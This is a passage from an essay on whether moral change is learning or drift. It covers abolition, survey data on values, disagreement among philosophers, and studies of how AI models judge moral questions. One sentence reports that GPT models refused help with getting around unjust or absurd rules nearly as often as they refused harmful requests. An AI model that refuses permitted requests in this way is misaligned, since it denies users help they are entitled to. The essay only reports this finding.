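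Wealth may also change values. Huemer objects that if comfort made people liberal, aristocrats would have been liberals, but they were usually the ones oppressing everyone else. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that wealth can affect a whole society differently from the individuals in it. For example, richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, while richer people within a society spend a smaller share. So the views of aristocrats in a poor country are weak evidence of how values change when the whole country gets rich. The post concludes that rising wealth fits the data on values much better than the slow discovery of moral truth.

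Buchanan and Powell suggest that because outsiders sometimes brought disease or competed for scarce food, people may have evolved to exclude them in harsh conditions and to be more welcoming in safe ones. As Cofnas points out, this leaves out the treatment of women, whom men oppressed for reasons other than seeing them as dangerous outsiders.

### The abolition of slavery

The abolition of slavery is the hardest case for the view that moral change is only drift, because the people who ended slavery had arguments. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest that appealed to the Golden Rule and asked whether its readers would accept being slaves themselves. In 1738 the Quaker Benjamin Lay stabbed a hollow book with a sword at a religious meeting, splashing nearby slave owners with red juice from a bladder inside it. British campaigners later collected testimony from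 sailors and former slaves and printed a diagram of people packed into the hold of a slave ship.

Most of the campaigning against slavery asked people to apply principles they already held to facts they had avoided thinking about. This fits Moody-Adams's account well, but fits less well with the idea that somebody discovered a new moral truth. Hopster, relying on work by Nigel Pleasants, points out that people had recognised the case against slavery well before the campaigns gained momentum. On this account, the campaigns succeeded once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. Before then, people could more easily treat slavery as a regrettable necessity.

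A realist can accept this and say that wage labour removed an excuse that had kept people from seeing that slavery was wrong. Economics also leaves a good deal unexplained. The historian Seymour Drescher argues that Britain's slave colonies were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Britain freed most of the slaves in its empire in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. That is hard to explain by economic interest alone, although paying the owners shows who had political power.

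The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks the British abolitionist movement might never have happened. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he describes how people in Britain disapproved of slavery for decades without organising against it. The American Revolution changed this. Each side called the other hypocritical about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show moral worth. William MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was far from inevitable and that slavery could have survived into the industrial age.

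If they are right, the fact that every country has abolished slavery is weaker evidence than it seems. Huemer thinks it would be too great a coincidence if each country had its own local reasons. But if one movement spread, partly because Britain used its navy and diplomats to pressure other countries, then the abolitions are closer to a single event than to almost 200 separate discoveries. Not every early abolition lasted, either. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, after an uprising by enslaved people in what is now Haiti, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802.

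Abolitionists could have learned something about morality even if luck was involved, just as Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould happened to grow on a dish. Scientists become more confident that a discovery is real when others make it independently, as Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. The closest parallel for slavery is that enslaved people in many unconnected societies ran away or rebelled. But self-interest explains why they rejected their own enslavement, so their resistance doesn't show that they thought slavery was wrong for everyone.

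### Countries that are moving apart

Huemer also assumes that societies are becoming more alike. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 with data from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. They compared answers to 40 questions that appeared in every round of the survey, given by 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022.

Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, mainly because rich Western countries changed faster than the rest. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

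This counts against Huemer's premise, but also against a simple explanation based on wealth. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The values of neighbouring countries have become more similar, which suggests that people learn their values partly from those nearby.

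Huemer could reply that Canada and Hong Kong are moving in the same direction at different speeds. If one country starts changing 40 years before another, the gap between them grows for 40 years and closes later, so surveys covering only those 40 years could make a delay look like a lasting difference. The divergence did slow in the later surveys. This reply doesn't work for Pakistan, where support for obedience rose. It also makes his theory harder to test, because any gap could count as a delay.

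The study doesn't bear on his strongest evidence, which concerns slavery, torture and conquest. Countries diverged most on questions about sex, family and death, including divorce, abortion and euthanasia. He could narrow his claim to say that societies converge on a small core of liberal values. But self-interest more easily explains agreement on a smaller core, since nearly everyone wants to avoid being enslaved or tortured.

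### Unpopular verdicts that later won

A fairer test of moral learning would be to look at what individual thinkers concluded when almost everyone around them disagreed. In about 1785 the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on sex between men, which England then punished by hanging. He considered the harms people blamed on it, such as a falling population, and found no good reason to punish it. England and Wales legalised it in 1967. The essay wasn't published in full until 1978, so it can't have caused the legalisation, although Bentham's other work may have helped.

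Cases like this are impressive, but the same thinkers also reached verdicts that most people now reject.

| Writer | Later widely accepted | Later widely rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locke | Governments should tolerate other churches | They should not tolerate atheists |
| Bentham | Sex between men should not be a crime | Torture is justified in some rare cases |
| John Stuart Mill | Women should have equal rights | Despotism is a legitimate way to rule "barbarians" |

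Locke's and Mill's mistakes were common opinions of their time, as Huemer would expect of halfway reformers. Eugenics is a harder case for him. In the early 20th century many American scientists, doctors and progressive politicians supported the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit to have children, and state programmes eventually sterilised more than 60,000. These reformers were educated and influential, and they saw themselves as more rational than their religious opponents. Huemer can say that people later corrected the mistake, but the qualities that he thinks make reformers usually right had helped to spread it.

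Researchers could avoid picking only the successes by collecting every unpopular moral verdict from a sample of old books before checking what later generations thought. Suppose they found 200, of which 40 eventually became common opinion. That wouldn't mean much by itself, but suppose 80 of the verdicts came from writers who had also reasoned well about questions with checkable answers, and 28 of those 80 (35%) became common opinion, compared with 12 of the other 120 (10%). The difference would suggest that good reasoning helps people anticipate later moral views. The researchers would still have to leave out verdicts that succeeded because the writer was famous, and they would be measuring agreement with later opinion, which could itself be wrong.

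### Knowledge that people lose or never had

Even if people gain moral knowledge, they might lose it. In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Sarah McGrath works from the hypothesis that people can gain and lose moral knowledge in all the ways they gain and lose ordinary knowledge of the world. Someone who knows where a well is can forget, or can change their mind when a trusted neighbour gives them false information. Similarly, a child who knows that it is wrong to hurt foreigners might lose this knowledge after years of propaganda from teachers he has good reason to trust.

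If McGrath is right, a setback such as Napoleon's restoration of slavery doesn't prove that people never knew better. Later opinion isn't automatically wiser, either. For example, if Cofnas's foragers knew that no man should rule another by force, farming societies forgot it for thousands of years.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something terrible without realising it, because nearly every past society did. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but still crucified people and kept slaves.

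Williams also argues from the number of ways a society could go wrong. If killing a pig were even a hundredth as bad as killing a person, slaughtering a hundred million pigs, as Americans do each year, would be as bad as killing a million people. Prisons, abortion and foreign poverty raise similar worries. Suppose someone is 95% sure, on each of 15 independent questions, that society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is avoiding catastrophic mistakes on all 15 is then 0.95^15, or about 46%.

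Moral questions aren't fully independent. A society that is right about one may well be right about others for the same reason, so the chance of avoiding all 15 mistakes could be higher than 46%. Williams still thinks 46% is too high, because there are many more than 15 possible mistakes and some are more than 5% likely. He concludes that societies should treat moral research as urgent, and should save resources and stay flexible so they can change quickly when they find a mistake.

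The argument from history depends on whether moral change is learning. Williams addresses the argument to fellow realists and judges past societies by what he takes to be the right values. If values only drift, history still gives us good reason to expect that our descendants will condemn us, but no reason to think they will be right.

### Telling learning from drift

Hard times could provide some evidence about whether moral change is learning. If people hold liberal values only because they are rich and safe, those values should weaken when their country becomes poor or faces an invasion. People usually remember what they have learned when they become poorer, so values that survived a long crisis would count in favour of learning. Losing those values would be less informative, because people can lose knowledge too.

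Comparing many societies that had never been in contact would help, but hardly any remain. Adapting the forecasting test that uses AI systems trained only on old texts might partly substitute for this. Researchers could use only texts written up to 1700, avoid rewarding any particular moral conclusion, and ask the systems whether slavery is wrong. Most of those texts would accept slavery or ignore it. If the systems condemned it more often as they became better at reasoning, this would be good evidence that abolition was more than an accident of British politics. If the better reasoners only produced cleverer defences of slavery, drift would look more likely.

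The first result wouldn't clearly support realism, because the old texts also contain the Golden Rule. The systems might only have worked out what people in 1700 were already committed to, which is what Moody-Adams means by progress and what a subjectivist like Carlsmith would expect. Working that out may be enough for someone who wants to know whether slavery is wrong.

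## Whether careful reasoners reach the same moral answers

Wars, wages and navies helped to change moral opinion in the past, so history is a poor guide to where careful reasoning alone would lead. If people who reasoned well kept reaching the same moral views from different starting points, they would probably be discovering something real about morality. If they stayed divided, Ord's long reflection might end in permanent disagreement, and a superintelligence's answer might be just another opinion.

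### Disagreement that survives the facts

Some moral disputes are really about facts, and would end once somebody found those facts out. Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would continue between people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned well and were willing to change their minds. The argument from disagreement uses this idea against moral realism:

1. If there are objective moral truths, rational and fully informed people would agree about nearly all moral questions.
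2. They would still disagree about many of them.
3. So there are no objective moral truths.

Patrick Hassan calls the first step the Convergence Thesis in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, and many philosophers on both sides accept it. The thesis requires only near-complete agreement, so realism would survive if the only dispute left was whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity.

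A realist can reject the first step, as Sarah McGrath does, because even good reasoners might be unable to discover some moral truths. The second step is hard to test because no one is fully informed. The argument may also undermine itself, since well-informed philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true, but few of them conclude that there is no truth about that.

But even if the argument fails to refute realism, lasting disagreement would make it hard to know what is right. There might well be a right answer, but the ministers couldn't tell which it was, just as they couldn't tell which machine to trust when two scored equally well on checkable questions and gave opposite advice.

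The philosopher Michael Smith answered the argument in 1994 by saying that bitter moral disputes have ended before, partly through argument, so we can expect today's to end too. He thought the best explanation for why they ended was that people were converging on moral truths. Huemer's argument from the liberal trend is a later version of the same idea.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Hassan grants that moral views have converged but denies that this supports realism. People can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments, even when they have been arguing. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. In another, from the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of its movement differed widely at first but converged once they had to tell a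 group what they saw.

People can also come to agree without being persuaded by arguments. Tastes can converge without anyone discovering a correct answer, as when people all over the world came to wear the same brands of trainers. A society may settle on shared moral rules because its members need to follow the same ones, even if it doesn't matter which, just as a football team needs its players to wear the same colour. Power can also produce agreement. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and the converts' descendants grew up believing in the religion their ancestors had adopted for convenience.

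Scientists also care about their careers and their colleagues' opinions. Hassan thinks their agreement is still better evidence than moral agreement, because they usually agree about which experiment would settle a dispute, and people who disagree about morality have no comparable method. He also finds it implausible that scientists agree out of fear of dissenting, since they make their names by overturning old views. That seems too generous to scientists, who have often mocked good ideas. The shared method is the better reason, because a later experiment can show that a mocked idea was right.

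Huemer thinks that anti-realists who would count moral disagreement as evidence against realism must also count agreement as evidence for it. He is right as a matter of probability, but the two effects can be very different in size. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance. They think moral views have a 90% chance of converging if realism is true, and an 80% chance if it is false, because trade and social pressure would bring people together anyway. Convergence should then raise their confidence in realism to about 53%, while a failure to converge should lower it to about 33%.

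| What they observe | Probability of realism afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Moral views converge | 53% |
| Moral views don't converge | 33% |

If Hassan is right that people would probably have come to agree anyway, we learn very little from their agreement. He limits his claim to ordinary people and leaves open whether we would learn more from agreement among moral philosophers.

### What philosophers think

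Philosophers don't agree much either. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view:

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |

The 2020 survey covered more departments and let people choose several theories at once, so the rise in support for all three theories doesn't mean much. In both years, most philosophers accepted moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, but no theory of what those truths are came close to a majority. The majority for realism is weak evidence too, because people who doubt it may be less likely to spend their lives studying ethics. The small rise in its support over 11 years could also come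 from changes in who answered.

Philosophers agree somewhat more about particular cases. In 2020, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge to his death, 56% would refuse and 22% would push him. This suggests that people can agree about a case without sharing a theory, although the 22% who would push the man are too many for the footbridge result to count as a consensus.

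Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether such verdicts are stable. In experiments published in 2012, they gave pairs of cases like these to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. People who first read about pushing the man tended to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. The order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed at the end, so some apparently adjusted their principles to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

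In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had answered too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. They also tested the effect of wording, using a choice between two ways to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Saying that 200 people will be saved describes the same result as saying that 400 will die, but people tend to prefer an option when it is described the first way. Neither the delay nor expertise made a difference. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment were no less affected.

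These results count against the idea that current training in ethics frees people from irrelevant influences. They don't show that reflection never helps, because participants spent only a few minutes on a questionnaire and a year of thought might do more. Many also gave the same verdict in either order. A machine would have an advantage over Ines, the minister who could hear two objections for the first time in only one order. Its designers could restart it from the same state and give it the objections in the other order. If its answer changed, they would at least know that the order had mattered.

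### Why convergence may not come

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), ask whether moral convergence would be widespread, accurate and motivational if nearly everyone had superintelligent advice. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. Such convergence would mean that most people with power came to hold the correct view about what makes the future good, and wanted to act on it. They would have to want what is best, whatever that turned out to be. Someone who would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better doesn't meet this condition.

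Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that careful reasoners will reach the same moral answers, and they aren't reassured by how much people agree today. Nearly everyone values health, partly because it is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a malaria programme. Given enormous power, the first might fill the world with minds that feel constant bliss but have hardly any desires, which the second would consider almost worthless.

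People also agree because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, after the church's president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who started at the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by 10 degrees are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

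Superintelligent advisers might keep people's moral views from diverging by correcting their mistakes. Each person could have billions of simulated versions of themselves reflect for millions of years. But many people might choose advisers to support the views they already have, as politicians do. Others might ignore the results of the reflection. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after ages of reflection, you would see no reason to favour them over a stranger.

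The essay's main argument is that people may not come to share the same moral goals whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view will probably seem strange to most people, so they may learn what is right without wanting to do it. If believing it would change what they want, they may prefer not to find out. If realism is false, nothing outside people's own values would lead them to agree. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People also differ in how they want to reflect, the problem that left Carlsmith with many possible ideal selves.

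The realist half of this argument is about motivation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people would be more likely to share correct beliefs if realism were true. So that half gives little reason to doubt that a superintelligence could find out what is right. The other half depends on how precise the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think rough agreement isn't enough, because small moral differences could mean losing most of the value the future might have, but it may be enough for someone who wants to know whether torture is wrong.

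### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence. Perhaps only a minority would find the correct view and care about acting on it, but that minority could bargain with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the minority to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

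Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to settle. A majority with 99% of the resources cares almost entirely about having a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a minority with 1% wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If they divided the galaxies in proportion to their resources, the minority would get ten. But they could trade instead, with the majority keeping the Milky Way and the minority taking the other 999, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

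This trade works because the groups want different things. Two groups that both want as many resources as possible, for incompatible purposes, have much less to trade. Similar groups can be the worst placed to trade. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, either could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with each other.

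The people who disagree about the vaccines would find it hard to make the galaxy deal. Someone who wants the highest average welfare can't ignore people far away, because they count towards the average too. If the Milky Way held 100 billion people with a welfare of 90 and the other galaxies held 10 trillion people with a welfare of 10, the average would be about 11.

Threats could also make bargaining disastrous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he pays her. Even if people rarely carried out such threats, on views that give suffering extra weight, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that if a few people gained all the power, perhaps none of them would hold the correct moral view.

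MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%. Like the parliament of theories, trade lets people act well together while they still disagree, but it doesn't show which view is correct.

### Moral verdicts from AI systems

AI systems provide another test, because researchers can put the same questions to several of them under the same conditions. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes his laboratory's results as of 2026. His team checks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. Lazar doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

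By that standard the best models do well. Their analyses of moral cases met about 60–70% of the detailed marking criteria that philosophers had written for another project. Lazar and a colleague then asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, and their scores rose as high as 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

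The models did less well at keeping their judgements consistent. His team wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each running from a weaker to a stronger version of the same thing, and asked models to choose between these and other statements. For example, a model that sometimes prefers saving ten lives to some other good should prefer saving a hundred at least as often. The best models scored 70–80% for this kind of consistency, while a model that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant scored 10%.

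None of this shows that the models have found moral truths, since two opposite answers can both be reasonable. Developers' choices also affect how models respond. When Lazar and his colleagues asked for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often as they refused harmful requests. xAI's Grok helped with many requests of both kinds. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two apart.

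Models from different companies often agree about simple cases, though. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for human annotators. For some questions they also picked their reasons from a list that included harm, honesty, justice and respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number that at least one of them chose.

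| Overlap in reasons | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an act is wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Whether an excuse is reasonable | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The models resembled one another more than people resembled one another, and models and people resembled each other least. The models may be alike because they all detect something people miss, or because they picked up the same habits. Machidon and colleagues add that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. They chose short, clear questions, so high agreement isn't surprising. The questions came from a public collection, so some may have been in the models' training data.

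Harder or messier cases reveal more differences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four older models that judged 2,939 everyday conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. When asked about the same conflict repeatedly, one model gave identical verdicts in 96.1% of cases, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. Altering the story was most likely to change a model's verdict in the cases where its repeated verdicts differed.

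*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different companies' models give different weight to concerns such as loyalty, and that more capable models are further from a human baseline. The sample was small, and the author calls the results preliminary. If they hold up, they could mean that better reasoners avoid some human errors, or just that companies train newer models more heavily to follow the same corporate idea of good behaviour.

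### Ten judges who count as one

Agreement is strong evidence when judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten machines, each right 70% of the time, answer a moral question for which yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If all ten say yes and their mistakes are independent, the odds that yes is right are almost 5,000 to 1. If they are copies of one machine, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as if only one had answered.

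Most real groups are somewhere in between. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.9, this is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as |
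| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping, because a group whose answers have correlation *r* can never provide more information than 1 ÷ *r* independent judges. A civilisation that asked a million similar AIs about population ethics might learn little more than it would from asking one.

The 0.9 is invented, but researchers have measured the correlation on questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and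 that using models from different families didn't get rid of the shared errors.

AI models may make the same moral mistake because companies train them on much of the same public writing. If most of that writing contains the mistake, all the models may learn it. Companies then adjust the models using ratings from people who may share the mistake too.

For moral questions, the correlation could be higher or lower than these figures. Nobody can measure it directly, because researchers would need to know which answers are mistakes to find out how often two judges make the same one, and on a disputed moral question they can see only whether the judges agree.

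Shang Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that there could be universal moral truths even if future AIs developed moral views of their own and agreed with people about very little, because either side could be badly mistaken. Both could also be mistaken, even when they agree. For example, if an AI had learned from human writing that animals' pain hardly matters, its agreement with us would only repeat what people had written.

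Lu thinks current language models don't have moral views of their own, because they can't derive their own principles, form intentions based on them or revise them. That may no longer be true of the best models. But being able to revise its principles wouldn't by itself make a model's views independent, just as being clever doesn't by itself make a child's views independent of his parents'.

### Agreement that would be evidence

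Agreement among careful reasoners would be stronger evidence that moral questions can be decided if the reasoners had started with very different views and had no reason to please one another. It would also be stronger if they agreed more as they became better at reasoning. They would need to agree about a question that divides people now, such as whether to maximize total or average welfare.

Researchers could train one group of AI systems to lean towards the total view and another towards the average view, using separate collections of text and rewarding neither group for changing its answers. They would then give both groups the same arguments in random order, with plenty of time to reason. Before seeing the arguments, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second might favour the total view.

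| First group favouring the total afterwards | Second group favouring the total afterwards | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 88% | Something in the arguments pulls both groups the same way |
| 81% | 19% | Starting points decide the answer |
| 52% | 49% | Thinking makes them less sure without giving them an answer |

The first result would be impressive, but the researchers would have to rule out a shared bias, such as a preference for simple theories. They could check for this by asking the same systems about matters of taste. If thinking also led both groups to the same favourite colour, their agreement about population would be much weaker evidence. The researchers could also remove one argument at a time to see which one had changed the systems' answers, then ask people to look for a flaw in it.

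A subjectivist could still say that these systems, like the ones trained on old texts, had only worked out what human values imply. To rule that out, researchers would need reasoners whose values didn't come from people. But people might not be able to tell whether such a reasoner's word for "right" meant the same as theirs, which is Eklund's problem again.

A small piece of evidence suggests that careful reasoners may not reach the same moral answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares how five families of models answer moral questions with and without extra reasoning. The models labelled their own answers, at least three-quarters of them as utilitarian or duty-based. Extra reasoning shifted the balance between these labels in different directions for different families. This doesn't settle the question, because the labels are a crude measure and the models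 reasoned for far less time than long-term reflection would involve.
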